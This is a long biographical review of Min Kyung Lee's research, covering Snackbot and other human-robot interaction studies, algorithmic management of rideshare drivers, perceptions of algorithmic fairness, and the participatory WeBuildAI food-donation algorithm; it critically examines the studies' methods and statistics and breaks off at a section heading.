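# Min Kyung Lee: from robot research at Carnegie Mellon to participatory AI at UT Austin

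## Design training and robot research at Carnegie Mellon, to 2013

Min Kyung Lee is a researcher in human-computer interaction at the University of Texas at Austin. She studies how people respond when robots and software take on work that involves dealing with people, from bringing a snack to an office door to deciding who gets which job. Her best-known research is on algorithmic management, in which software and the rules around it do a manager's work, and on ways for the people affected to help design such systems. Her publications had 9,189 citations by November 2024, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). She began with robots, and according to the University of Texas at Austin's page *Min Kyung Lee*, they still inspire her work.

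Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use and respond to computing systems. HCI researchers care more about what people do with a program, where they do it and how it affects them than about how fast the program runs. The essay *Putting the Person Back Into Personalization* includes Gordon Baxter's summary of the field as being about "particular people doing particular things in particular contexts". Human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together, shares most of its methods with HCI. But a robot has a body and moves around in other people's space, and people are quick to treat it as some kind of social creature.

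Researchers in both fields often want to know how people would respond to abilities that machines do not yet have. Lee's main robot studies rely on one way to find out, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person operates part of the machine while participants treat it as if it were acting alone.

### From industrial design to the smart home

Lee earned a bachelor's degree in industrial design in 2004 at KAIST, the Korean science and technology university, with an exchange year in industrial engineering in Lyon. She was briefly an interaction designer at Philips, Motorola and SK Telecom, where she worked on the interface for a home robot. She then completed a master's degree in interaction design at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2007 and stayed for a doctorate in its HCI Institute.

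Her early research at Carnegie Mellon was about smart homes for families in which both parents have jobs. The team faced a common problem in designing for unfamiliar technology. Sketches are easy to make, but people struggle to say from them how they would live with the technology. A working system teaches a lot, but it is so expensive to build that the team must commit to a single idea before learning anything. *Rapidly Exploring Application Design Through Speed Dating* (Davidoff, Lee and colleagues, 2007) proposed a method between these two. Like the singles' evenings it is named after, speed dating offers many short encounters instead of one long one.

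It begins with what they call need validation. Researchers draw storyboards, each with a need they believe they saw in their fieldwork and a device that meets it, and show them to small groups of the people concerned. After each one, they ask about the need, and they steer the group back if it starts discussing the device. They are looking for needs that people recognize in themselves, because people rarely see the value of a product that meets a need only the researcher has noticed. The smart-home team sorted more than 100 concepts into 21 categories and drew a scene for each from the life of an invented family. Parents ranked highest the scene about remembering when it is their turn to bring the snack for a child's class.

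People then act out scenes. The team combined three things it was unsure about to make 27 scenes: the child's activity (soccer, ballet or school), the moment (the start of a season, an ordinary day or a day when the routine breaks down) and how much initiative the house takes. Sixteen parents played themselves in nine scenes each, over two hours, in a "house" of white foam board with the refrigerator drawn on a whiteboard. The exercise took two weeks and required no working technology.

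The acting changed the team's mind about what to build. The storyboards had suggested that parents wanted help gathering the right gear, and one popular board showed a father hunting for his daughter's ballet shoes. But when the house told parents that their son's soccer uniform was still in the dryer, they objected strongly, because remembering it was his job and forgetting it would teach him something. They were glad to hear that a daughter had left without her lunch, since she would go hungry. A reminder system based only on the storyboards would have treated the two cases alike.

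Davidoff and colleagues say the grid only looks like an experiment. It does not hold everything else constant, so it cannot show that a pushier house caused a given reaction, and some scenes had only about five performers. Still, the method has lasted as a way to find out early that an idea is wrong. Odom, Zimmerman and colleagues, including Lee, developed the acting stage further in *A Fieldwork of the Future with User Enactments* (2012), which won a best paper award. Alberta CoLab, a design lab in the Alberta government, also lists the method, warning in *Speed Dating* that it is quick but does not go deep.

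### Building Snackbot

Lee's doctoral research moved from homes to offices. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and HCI Institute were jointly building Snackbot, a wheeled robot four and a half feet tall that carried snacks on a tray to people's offices. *The Snackbot* (2009), by Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues, documents the 24 months of design work by five faculty members, five graduate students and seven undergraduates. The Robotics Institute's *Snackbot* page now lists the project as inactive.

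Much of the research on social robots took place in laboratories, or in museums where visitors met the robot once. People are curious about a new robot, but the curiosity wears off, so a first meeting reveals little about how they will respond to it by the twentieth. To study longer-term use, researchers need the same people to keep meeting the same robot, and people will not do that for long unless they get something out of it. The robot offered snacks such as apples, which gave people a reason to keep using it, since the vending machines in the two campus buildings sold mostly packaged, fattening food. *Robots in the Wild*, a study of Roomba vacuum cleaners, followed 30 households for six months because of a similar concern about novelty, but Roombas do not visit people at their doors and talk with them.

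Many of the design decisions were trade-offs. The team gave up a home-built base for a commercial one, which was quieter and more reliable but had a recommended load of 50 pounds. Tests suggested that the robot could carry 70 to 80 pounds and still run for an acceptable time, but to stay within even that limit, the builders had to use fiberglass and neoprene and cut pieces out of the torso. A fully humanlike body might have seemed friendlier, but the mechanics were too complicated to last for months in a corridor, so the team chose simple shapes with a head, a face and arms that did not move.

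A separate experiment with 72 participants tested prototypes that were 44, 50.5 and 56 inches tall. People thought the tallest was about right and liked being able to look it in the eye. Height made no difference to how friendly or intelligent the robot seemed. But people chose the words "servile", "obedient" and "submissive" for the smallest one, which didn't fit the designers' aim of making a co-worker.

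Conversation was harder. In a trial with 12 people, nearly half of the prepared phrases were unsuitable because people departed from the script, sometimes deliberately to see where it would break. The speech synthesizer could not produce the rising tone of a question, so the designers replaced "Would you like an apple?" with a statement that the robot wanted to know whether the person would like one. A jingle borrowed from ice cream trucks annoyed people in the office, so the designers removed it.

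### When the robot brings the wrong drink

A robot that works among people for months will make mistakes in front of them. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested how a robot might respond to its mistakes, and won the Best Paper Award at that year's main human-robot interaction conference.

The experiment was an online survey. The researchers kept 317 of the 457 people who responded, after removing repeat entries, rushed answers and the like. Each participant watched a 30-second video of one of two robots, Snackbot or the less humanlike HERB, and then read a short illustrated story in which Chris, who has a hurt knee, asks the robot for a Coke. The robot brings a Coke in the control version and a Sprite in the others. In some versions, it warns Chris beforehand that telling sodas apart might be hard. After the mistake, the robot either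 apologizes, gives Chris the drink for free, offers options (it can try again, or Chris can show it a picture of a Coke) or just says "OK". Chris ends up with a Sprite whichever response the robot gives. The two robots, a warning or none, and the four responses made 16 versions, and a control for each robot brought the total to 18.

On a five-point scale, participants put Chris's satisfaction at 4.64 when the robot got the order right and 2.16 when it got the order wrong and did nothing about it. A free drink was the most effective of the three remedies, but it raised the figure only to 2.68, recovering about a fifth of the loss. An apology brought it to 2.46 and options to 2.36, but neither improvement was statistically clear. The remedies ranked differently on other measures. Apology was the only one that made people like the robot more, feel closer to it and think it more competent. Options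 most increased the belief that Chris would use the service again. The advance warning improved opinions of the robot but did not change that belief.

Lee and her co-authors had also asked participants what they want from a waiter or waitress. People who value a good relationship with the server responded best to the apology, and rated the free drink almost as low as no remedy. People who want efficiency preferred the free drink. The researchers therefore recommended matching the remedy to the person. They proposed that a greeting could serve as the cue, because Lee had found in earlier work that people who greet a robot go on to treat it more sociably. However, 42 percent of the sample scored high on both attitudes, and it is not obvious which remedy the robot should pick for them.

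The larger weakness is that participants guessed how a fictional person would feel about a fictional error, rather than experiencing one themselves. Lee and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their results. The question still interests researchers. In *Designing with Fallibility*, Muravyov and Cila describe a line of research that now treats robot failures as material for design as well as problems to remove.

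### Two months with the same robot

In *Designing Adaptive Robotic Services*, Lee and Forlizzi (2009) argued that the usual diagrams for planning a service could not capture one in which the customers, and the robot's information about them, keep changing. Snackbot's deliveries on one floor of a computer science building, from February to June 2011, made it possible to test whether such information was useful. Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues (2012) report the experiment in *Personalization in HRI*.

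Twenty-one people took part: eleven graduate students, eight staff members, a postdoctoral researcher and a professor. They ordered free snacks on a website, and the robot brought them on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons. Each person had the service for about two months and met the robot nine times on average, for a little over a minute each time. The robot navigated the corridors by itself, but a hidden operator opened doors, watched through its camera and clicked through a fixed script for each conversation. Participants wondered how much the robot did on its own, but none believed they were talking to a person through it.

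The robot made small talk with everyone about the weather, baseball or the coming exams. After about four visits, it began to draw on its records when talking to nine of the 21 people. It remarked on a favorite snack, told people how often it had missed them, or apologized for the number of times it had broken down in front of them. The other twelve continued to get small talk. The researchers assigned each of the ten hallways to one treatment or the other because people could overhear their neighbors.

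Near the end, the robot asked each person to suggest stops for a visitors' tour, join it in a neck stretch and accept a mystery snack instead of the one they had ordered. The personalized group was clearly more willing, with a combined score of 0.49 against −0.45 for the comparison group. The score combined the three tasks, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Members of the personalized group also volunteered more about themselves, at 0.68 instances per visit compared with 0.25 in the comparison group. Their own rate in the early visits had been 0.26. One gave the robot a battery as a present. In the comparison group, the share who stood upright to talk to the robot fell from 66 to 39 percent, and more people leaned on the door frame.

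The fairest test is whether the personalized group changed more over time than the other group. It did on self-disclosure (p = 0.03), but the differences in laughter (p = 0.07) and in flattery and gifts (p = 0.1) missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Personalization had no measurable effect on satisfaction with the service, which was above 6 out of 7 in both groups, perhaps because the snacks were free. Personalization could also embarrass people. One participant disliked being told at her office door how many peanut butter cups she had been ordering.

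A second paper, probably the more surprising one, came from the same four months. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) looked at how the robot affected relations among the people on the floor. The researchers had not planned to study ripple effects, which they defined as social consequences beyond the encounter that set them off.

People talked with Snackbot at their office doors, where others could listen, and they learned to be more polite to it from what they overheard. One woman who had been telling the robot to go away became more polite after hearing a colleague wish it a good day. Another participant told the robot that someone would program its tour for it, and an officemate scolded, "Now you've gone and made Snackbot feel bad." The participant apologized to the robot at the next visit. In one hallway, people called delivery days "Snackbot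 days" and came out of their offices to socialize. In a shared lab, people took turns impersonating absent colleagues to collect their snacks.

The robot also caused jealousy. In a hallway with five participants, people noticed that it visited one woman first, and they decided it had a crush on her. When it asked for her at the wrong door, they took this as proof. The logs showed that it had spoken as many words to her as to anyone else. About a quarter of participants considered social talk from a machine an unwelcome interruption, and one described the robot as "an ATM that dispenses snacks."

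Most of the evidence here comes from interviews, and the supporting numbers need careful reading. The share of people who used words like "us" or "friend" with the robot rose from 13 to 25 percent. Lee and colleagues also write that over time people smiled more and were less likely to grab their snack before the robot offered it, but the averages printed beside both statements show the opposite. Someone may have swapped the labels, but as the paper stands, neither set of averages is reliable evidence.

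This study of one robot on one floor shows that office workers can build habits, rules and gossip around a scripted machine and keep them up after the first excitement, which by their own account wore off within two or three visits. A laboratory session could not have shown that. The study does not show how often the same would happen elsewhere, since the participants were in a computer science school, with free food, cameras running and engineers close by. It also does not show which part of the personalization mattered, because the personalized robot used several kinds of remark at once. That robot also took one or two more speaking turns, and the researchers admit it may have done better simply by talking more.

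They also warn that the culture of a hallway may have affected the results, and comparing the two papers adds to this concern. Two people from the hallway with the supposed crush seem to appear in the experiment under the same letters, both in the personalized group. If so, five of the nine people who got the personalized robot shared one unusually sociable hallway, and some of the warmth attributed to the robot's memory may have come from the neighbors.

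### Bodies at a distance, and objects from hand to hand

In the summer of 2010 Lee was a visiting scholar at Willow Garage, a robotics company in California, where she studied the Texai, a remotely operated robot. It was a screen, a camera and a microphone on wheels, about as tall as a short adult. An absent employee, called the "pilot", drove it around the office from a web browser, with his or her face live on the screen. For *Now, I Have a Body*, Lee and Takayama (2011) interviewed 20 people at the company that had developed the robot and used it for 18 months, then surveyed 54 people there and at two other firms.

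Pilots used it for planned meetings, but they valued the talk between meetings. Informal communication accounted for 76 percent of the good experiences people recalled, and unplanned meetings happened in hallways more than twice as often as in conference rooms. Regular pilots, but not occasional ones, said it sped up joint projects.

Colleagues seemed unsure whether to treat the machine as a person or an object. They made room for it in a circle, but some also rested their feet on it. They thought it ruder to turn down its volume without asking than to ask the pilot to do it, a distinction people don't usually make with a speakerphone. When the machine was too loud, they said that the pilot was too loud and shut their doors. The setting favored the machine, since the most experienced pilot had helped build it for his own use. Lee and Takayama say that their methods could not establish causes.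 In a later doctoral thesis on such machines, Boudouraki (2024) found that research on their value had been inconclusive.

Lee also worked with the roboticists Siddhartha Srinivasa, Maya Cakmak, Kyle Strabala and Anca Dragan on handovers, in which a robot passes an object to a person. The robot has to hold the object so that the person can take it, and make clear when it is ready to let go. The group's papers from 2011 to 2013 cover how people prefer a robot to present an object, how contrast in the robot's pose and timing can make the exchange fluent, and how partners signal their intent before they touch anything. One short paper used both people and trained dogs as models for robot handovers.

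Lee was a Siebel Scholar for 2012–2013, one of 85 students chosen from leading business, computer science and bioengineering schools, and received the Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence in 2013. She completed her PhD that fall with the thesis "Designing Personalization in Technology-Based Services". Sara Kiesler and Jodi Forlizzi, her partners on Snackbot from the start, co-chaired the committee, and John Zimmerman and Leila Takayama were the other members. Lee returned to personalization with both co-chairs in *Personalization Revisited* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2015), a paper on health services. Snackbot had used people's orders to guess what mattered to them, whereas the paper proposed helping people reflect on what mattered to them so that they could do the personalizing themselves.

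## Studies of algorithms as managers and of perceived fairness, from 2013

Lee stayed at Carnegie Mellon for six years after her PhD. According to her CV, she was a postdoctoral fellow with Laura Dabbish in the HCI Institute from October 2013 to September 2015, then a research scientist in the Machine Learning Department's Center for Machine Learning and Health until December 2019. In 2015 she won a place in Rising Stars in EECS, a program for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. In her research summary for the program, *Designing human-centered algorithmic technologies*, she put her work on Uber and Lyft drivers first and her robots second.

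The new subject had higher stakes. Office workers could send Snackbot away and miss only a snack, but drivers who kept ignoring requests from the Uber app could lose the work.

### Managed by an app

Uber and Lyft drivers do gig work, taking jobs one at a time through a platform. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities about the software that assigned them rides. To check the drivers' accounts, they also interviewed 12 passengers and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums and 132 blog posts and other materials from the two companies. One of the researchers signed up as a Lyft driver, which gave the team access to the company's forum for new drivers.

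Their definition of algorithmic management includes both the software and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support it. Those devices cover much of what bothered the drivers. For example, people at the company decide how many requests a driver can turn down, even though software can do the counting.

Lee writes on her website, "I coined the term Algorithmic Management." Her claim seems fair, except that the paper had four authors. Dollars & Sense's *Taylor's Digital Stopwatch* credited the term to Lee and three other academics in 2015, and the article *Algorithmic Management* traces the concept to the same paper. Neither source rules out an earlier use of the phrase. According to Dollars & Sense, which cites the historian David Noble, companies have used computers to control workers since the 1960s but began using algorithms to do so only very recently.

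When a passenger asked for a ride, the software offered it to one driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. Drivers could not see the other requests and could refuse only by letting the time run out. Their cooperation depended partly on whether the request made sense to them. The companies said the closest driver got the job, but the software also used other factors, such as ratings and time logged in.

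One driver, who closely watched the other cars on the map, got a request from a passenger more than ten minutes away, in an area where three drivers should have been waiting. The driver thought all three were unlikely to have passed up a ride so close to them, concluded that the system had the locations wrong, and rejected the request. That may have been a mistake, but nothing on the screen explained the assignment. Another driver went 17 miles for a passenger without complaint because few drivers were out and he was the closest.

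Some drivers had worked out more about how requests were assigned than the companies told them. One knew that the longer a driver waited, the wider the area from which Lyft sent him requests, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant ones. Drivers who wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus parked among other drivers' cars, where the requests would go to someone else.

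The researchers were surprised that few drivers wanted more direct control over assignments. They suggest that the freedom to choose their hours made up for the lack of control, or that most drivers had never experienced anything else. One driver who also drove a taxi missed having that control. His taxi dispatch system showed him every request, and he had learned which ones led to airport trips on a Thursday afternoon.

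Surge pricing, which raises fares where demand exceeds supply, was less effective at directing drivers. The app colored surge areas on a map to attract them, but more than half of the drivers interviewed did not respond. The colors could change by the second, so the higher price might be gone by the time a driver arrived. Some drove mainly for companionship, and some thought surge prices were unfair. One driver had lived in the city for 35 years and trusted that experience more than the map.

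Whether drivers kept their access depended on their average five-star rating from passengers and the share of requests they accepted. Every refusal counted equally against the acceptance rate, so women who turned down men without profile pictures at night, for safety, were penalized like anyone else. Drivers who emailed the company to explain often got no reply. The star ratings encouraged good service (one driver kept a candy tray), but drivers whose average fell below 4.7 feared for their jobs. Drivers complained that passengers marked them down for traffic jams and surge prices, and believed that passengers rated them like restaurants, which rarely get perfect scores. Most of the passengers said they rated drivers more leniently than that.

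The forums were good for advice about ratings. A new driver with a 4.63 average got about 50 comments within two hours. But when someone asked why the software had sent them across the city, nobody knew, and people replied with sympathy and jokes.

The study documents ways people responded to such software but cannot show how common each one was. Nineteen of the 21 drivers worked part time, and people who depended on the income might have been less relaxed about control. The companies did not allow their staff to give interviews. The article *Algorithmic Management* criticizes research in the area for generalizing from single cases without enough theory or history, which is a good reason not to treat ridesharing in 2014 as a model of every workplace.

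Lee and colleagues recommended explaining individual assignments so that drivers would accept more of them. Their evidence for this was mixed. An explanation might have persuaded the driver who suspected a location error, but the driver at the traffic lights understood the system better than most and used that knowledge to avoid rides.

### A fair division that people think is unfair

Lee's next studies were about perceived fairness, meaning how fair people judge a decision to be. This can differ from whether the decision meets a formal criterion such as envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. Software can check for envy-freeness using the values people enter for each share, but people may care about things they never enter.

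In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) tested this with Spliddit, a free website that the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students built to divide things by such criteria. In the first of two laboratory studies, 55 people in small groups used it to divide imaginary rent or chores, real snacks, or the credit for winning a game. On a seven-point scale of fairness, 30 percent rated their own result at 4 or below, and 36 percent rated the group's result that low. Lee and Baykal describe these people as finding the results "less than fair", although 4 is the middle of the scale.

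Many people wanted everyone to get the same amount, whatever their preferences. Others would have given something up for a person with a good reason to want it, but Spliddit had no place to enter that. Many also struggled to turn their preferences into numbers. The chores page, for example, compared every task with one randomly chosen task, so hating that task could distort a person's answers for all the others.

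In the second study, 103 people divided chores such as washing dishes, mopping and sorting trash, and then did them in a laboratory kitchen. Sixteen groups divided the chores with Spliddit and 17 by discussion. People in the discussion groups rated the fairness of their own share at 6, compared with 4.76 for Spliddit users. There was also a clear gap in ratings of the group's result, but its size is uncertain because the printed figures for Spliddit include an impossible standard error. That gap was larger among people who tended to lead group discussions. Lee and Baykal had expected programmers to rate the algorithm more favorably, but if anything they rated it less favorably (p = 0.07).

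The participants were making a real decision about chores, which makes the experiment stronger evidence than a survey. But the two conditions differed in much more than whether an algorithm was used. People in the discussion groups heard one another's preferences, volunteered for tasks and could object before anything was final, while Spliddit users entered their numbers alone and got a result. The experiment shows that people preferred having a say to having none, but it didn't test how they would have felt about a human who divided the chores without asking them.

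### Human managers and algorithmic ones

Lee made that comparison in an online experiment in September 2016, reported in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). She kept 228 of 321 respondents after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or did not qualify. Each person read one of four short workplace stories, in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision, and rated the decision from 1 to 7. Lee expected people to think two of the decisions needed "mechanical" skills and two needed "human" ones, and a pilot survey of 21 people supported this.

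| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance (mechanical) | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling in a café worker at short notice (mechanical) | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview (human) | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating a call-center worker (human) | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

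Lee had predicted that people would find algorithms fairer than managers for hiring and evaluation, because those tasks leave more room for human bias, but people found them less fair. Those who read about a manager mostly said that making such decisions was the manager's job, while those who read about an algorithm said that it would look for keywords, miss whatever was hard to measure and misread tone of voice. Some thought using an algorithm was demeaning, and one wrote that the applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine." Lee had also expected algorithms to provoke weaker emotions, but for these two tasks they provoked more negative ones.

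The large gaps in the bottom half of the table are unlikely to be due to chance. But fewer than 30 people, on average, saw each version of a story, so the lack of a clear difference in the top half does not establish that people found managers and algorithms equally fair. And with only two stories of each type, the skills involved may not explain the difference between the halves. Hiring and evaluation also involve judging a person, whereas the other two decisions only set someone's tasks or hours.

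These participants were judging something that had happened to a fictional character, as were the people who had read about a robot bringing the wrong drink. Lee argues that people answer more honestly when a story is about a third person, but she also calls for studies of people with direct experience. She notes that defining an algorithm as a process or set of rules that a computer follows may have made algorithms seem neutral. The answers are also ten years old, and she expected the division between human and mechanical tasks to change as software improved.

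*Ruled by robots* (2024), a paper in the journal *Public Choice*, cites her finding as evidence that people will hand analytical tasks to an algorithm but are reluctant to hand over social ones. *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2024) compared different degrees of human involvement in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People gave the highest fairness scores to machine predictions with a lot of human involvement and the lowest to decisions that a machine made alone. They also gave purely human decisions lower scores when the subject was policing.

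### People who don't trust the human either

Participants in the 2016 experiment often defended the manager's decision by citing the manager's authority and qualifications. That defense is less convincing to people whom authorities have treated badly. The sample was 79 percent white and about 4 percent African American.

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, recruited roughly equal numbers of Black and white participants and kept 187. A first survey measured medical mistrust with 12 questions, such as whether doctors have the best interests of the participant's ethnic group in mind. Black participants averaged 3.93 and white participants 2.55. A week later, participants imagined sending photos of their skin to either a physician or an AI system for a cancer screening. The descriptions were otherwise the same.

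People with below-median mistrust rated the physician's decision as fairer than the AI's, 5.99 to 5.18, which matched the earlier pattern. People with high mistrust rated the two decisions 5.17 and 4.81, a difference that was not statistically clear. Their ratings of trust followed the same pattern. Lee and Rich concluded that earlier research had generalized from people who had little reason to distrust the human.

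The averages suggest that the gap narrowed because people with high mistrust had less faith in doctors. They rated both the AI and the physician lower than other people did, but the difference was larger for the physician. A hospital would therefore be wrong to read the result as enthusiasm for AI among Black patients.

The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than the labels "significant" and "not significant" imply. The preference for the physician was 0.81 points in one group and 0.36 in the other. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives this 0.45-point difference a standard error of about 0.33, so chance could easily produce it. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) provide outside support for the idea, reporting the effect described in their title, *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*. But Lee and Rich's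 experiment was again hypothetical, and its numbers alone would not settle whether the groups differ.

### A chance to change the result

Lee also asked what would make an algorithm's decision feel fairer to the people it affects. Psychologists who study procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made, have found that people accept even a bad result more readily if they think the process was fair. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee, Jain and colleagues applied this research to software. Their framework has two main parts, transparency and control. Control includes process control, which is influence over the evidence and rules that go into a decision, and outcome control, which is the power to change or correct a proposed decision.

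Lee and her coauthors criticized earlier studies, including her own, for relying on hypothetical cases, and had 71 people in 23 groups divide real food with Spliddit. The food ranged from potato chips to $5 chocolate bars, and participants kept what they got. They first saw only who had received what, and then an explanation of the algorithm and a grid showing everyone's preferences in points. Finally, they could move items around on the grid, first alone and then in a discussion with the group. They rated fairness after each stage.

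The explanation of the method did little by itself to make people see the results as fair. The grid had a stronger effect, which was positive for some people and negative for others. One woman who received most of the food had wondered whether the other person was being generous because she was a woman, and was relieved to see that the other person had wanted only certain items. People who had been happy with their first choice became less happy when they saw that others had many more or many fewer points.

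Some participants disagreed with the algorithm itself, which chooses the division with the largest product of everyone's points. Suppose one division gives three people 500 points each and another gives them 700, 700 and 300. The products are 125 million and 147 million, so the algorithm chooses the less equal division. One participant did not object when he read the explanation, but after seeing an uneven result he realized that he would rather have kept the totals close together.

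The grid also led twelve people to blame a bad result on whoever had entered the numbers, and one said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." That reaction calls for caution because a company might welcome it when its own software produces a bad result.

According to Lee and colleagues, every group considered the allocation fair after the last stage, although only 22 percent of groups had changed anything. Some people had tried to improve on the algorithm's allocation and found that they couldn't. Others came to see it as fair through the conversation. One was happy to let an item go after hearing that another person wanted it for a flight. But the points sometimes discouraged people from giving items away. In one group, a person who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, but the group kept the allocation after a third person pointed out that the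 gift would lower the giver's total.

The improvement is hard to attribute to outcome control itself, because every group went through the stages in the same order and participants could first change the result at the same stage as they could first talk. Lee and Baykal had already found that people rate decisions as fairer when they talk them over, and 26 participants in the new study mentioned the human side of the discussion. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) later treated explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision as separate factors.

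A higher rating for the same division may mean that people checked the result and found it reasonable, or only that they liked being asked. Similarly, a worker who can appeal a schedule but never gets it changed might feel better for a while. In this study, participants were dividing only snacks and could see everything.

The study grew out of a city office's request to Lee's group for a tool that nonprofit organizations could use to share resources such as donated food. Outcome control would let those organizations correct an allocation they disliked, but someone else would still set the rule behind it. In WeBuildAI, a project from the same years, Lee gave the people affected a say in the rule.

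## WeBuildAI: stakeholders design a food charity's algorithm, 2017 to 2019

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other recipient organization, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20 percent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations. This was unintentional and happened because dispatchers in a hurry tended to choose the organizations they remembered.

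The charity wanted software that would suggest recipients, partly to save time and partly to spread the food more evenly. But someone had to decide how much farther a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighborhood, which no calculation can settle. Lee worked on this with Leah Lizarondo of 412 Food Rescue and the computer scientists Anson Kahng and Ariel Procaccia, who helped build Spliddit. They asked the charity's stakeholders, the people who run, use or are affected by the service, to design the rule for suggesting recipients.

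### What people thought was fair

To learn what stakeholders wanted, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo first interviewed the charity's community manager, donors, volunteers, staff at recipient organizations, food pantry clients and members of the public for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017). The paper gives the total as 31, although its table lists 26.

Each person considered three ways to choose a recipient. The "efficient" way was to pick the closest organization, and the "equal" way was to draw one at random. The "equitable" way was also a random draw, but with better odds for organizations in greater need.

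All five pantry clients thought the equitable method was fairest. Donors liked a mixture of closeness and need. None of them preferred the equal draw, though three of the five volunteers did. A Black volunteer objected to choosing the closest organization because Black neighborhoods were far from the donors and would lose out again. Most staff at recipient organizations favored equity at first, but three of the five declined to rank the signs of need when the researchers asked them to. One didn't know whether ten years of hunger should count for more than ten weeks.

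The researchers suggest that people who meet recipients face to face find it harder to rank their needs. That may be true of volunteers and pantry staff, but the clients knew the need best and were willing to consider it. Each group had about five people, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

Volunteers choose their own trips, so an algorithm could select a deserving pantry and the food might still stay at the shop because no one agreed to deliver it. One volunteer interviewed was reluctant to take her son to certain parts of the city.

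### A model of each person

For WeBuildAI, the team recruited 23 participants: three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organizations. The work took a year, and 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

The researchers began by choosing the factors that the algorithm would consider. They took the ones that people had mentioned most often in the interviews and that had reliable data:

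- travel time
- the number of clients an organization serves
- access to healthy food in its clients' neighborhood
- household income there
- the poverty rate there
- weeks since its last donation
- its total donations over three months
- whether the food is a common type

They left out addresses and types of organization, which might have led participants to guess at the clients' race, gender or age.

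In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions. In each one, they chose which of two potential recipients, described with randomly generated details, should get the donation. Software then looked for a set of weights that would explain the person's choices. It gave each option a score, or utility, of β·x, which is the sum of the option's features (x), each multiplied by that person's weight for it (β).

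Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty, both measured from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 scores −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. A distant one with a travel time of 0.6 and poverty of 0.8 scores −1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2, so the model ranks it higher. The method allows for inconsistency by adding random variation to each score, so a person may choose either of two options with similar scores. The score represents how much good the person thinks a donation would do, not how much that person would benefit.

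The team also tried neural networks and decision trees, but this simple formula predicted choices best. However, a single weight for size cannot express the preference several participants had for medium-sized organizations over both small and large ones.

Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, deciding how many points each factor should earn. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 paired questions to retrain their learned models. The 15 who completed the process compared their learned model with their written rule without knowing which was which. They saw graphs of both and reviewed the cases where the two gave different results or where either one differed from the participant's own answers. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the written rule.

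The researchers tested both models on 50 new paired choices from each of 14 people. The learned models predicted between 56 and 94 percent of a person's choices, with an average of 83 percent. The written rules predicted between 68 and 92 percent, with an average of 78 percent. The comparison favored the learned models because they had been trained on the same kind of question and many participants had updated them after writing their rules.

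Some participants chose a model for reasons other than accuracy. One man from a recipient organization chose his written rule even though it matched only 76 percent of his answers, while the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A charity employee had written a rule that favored poor neighborhoods, but when she compared pairs, she thought about the day's deliveries and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because it seemed more practical. It is hard to say which of her models represented what she really believed, and testing their predictions cannot settle the question.

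### Counting the votes

For each donation, every person's model ranks all the available recipients. The Borda rule, a voting rule, then combines these rankings by giving points for each place. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The recipient with the most points comes first in the combined list.

All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each group's members shared its votes equally. In the final algorithm, which had 23 models, each of the three employees had about 15 percent of the votes, and each recipient organization had 3 percent.

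An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the staff rank three pantries A, C, B, and everyone else ranks them B, A, C.

| Group | Votes | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 92 | 0 | 46 |
| Everyone else | 54 | 54 | 108 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 146 | 108 | 46 |

Pantry A wins by 146 to 108. If each of the four groups had 25 votes, B would win by 150 to 125.

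Even with the study's weights, 54 of the 100 votes rank B above A. A wins because the staff put B last, behind C, a pantry that nobody else wants. If C were closed that day, B would win.

This also means voters can sometimes help their favorite by ranking its main rival dishonestly low. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same model votes on many donations that nobody can predict, but they say it needs testing in real use.

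The dispatcher sees the top twelve organizations, with each one's score, its average rank in each group and any factors on which it ranks in the top tenth, and then chooses. Almost all participants wanted a person to make the final decision, and one employee pointed out that a computer would never know which place loves peaches.

### Voting with imperfect models

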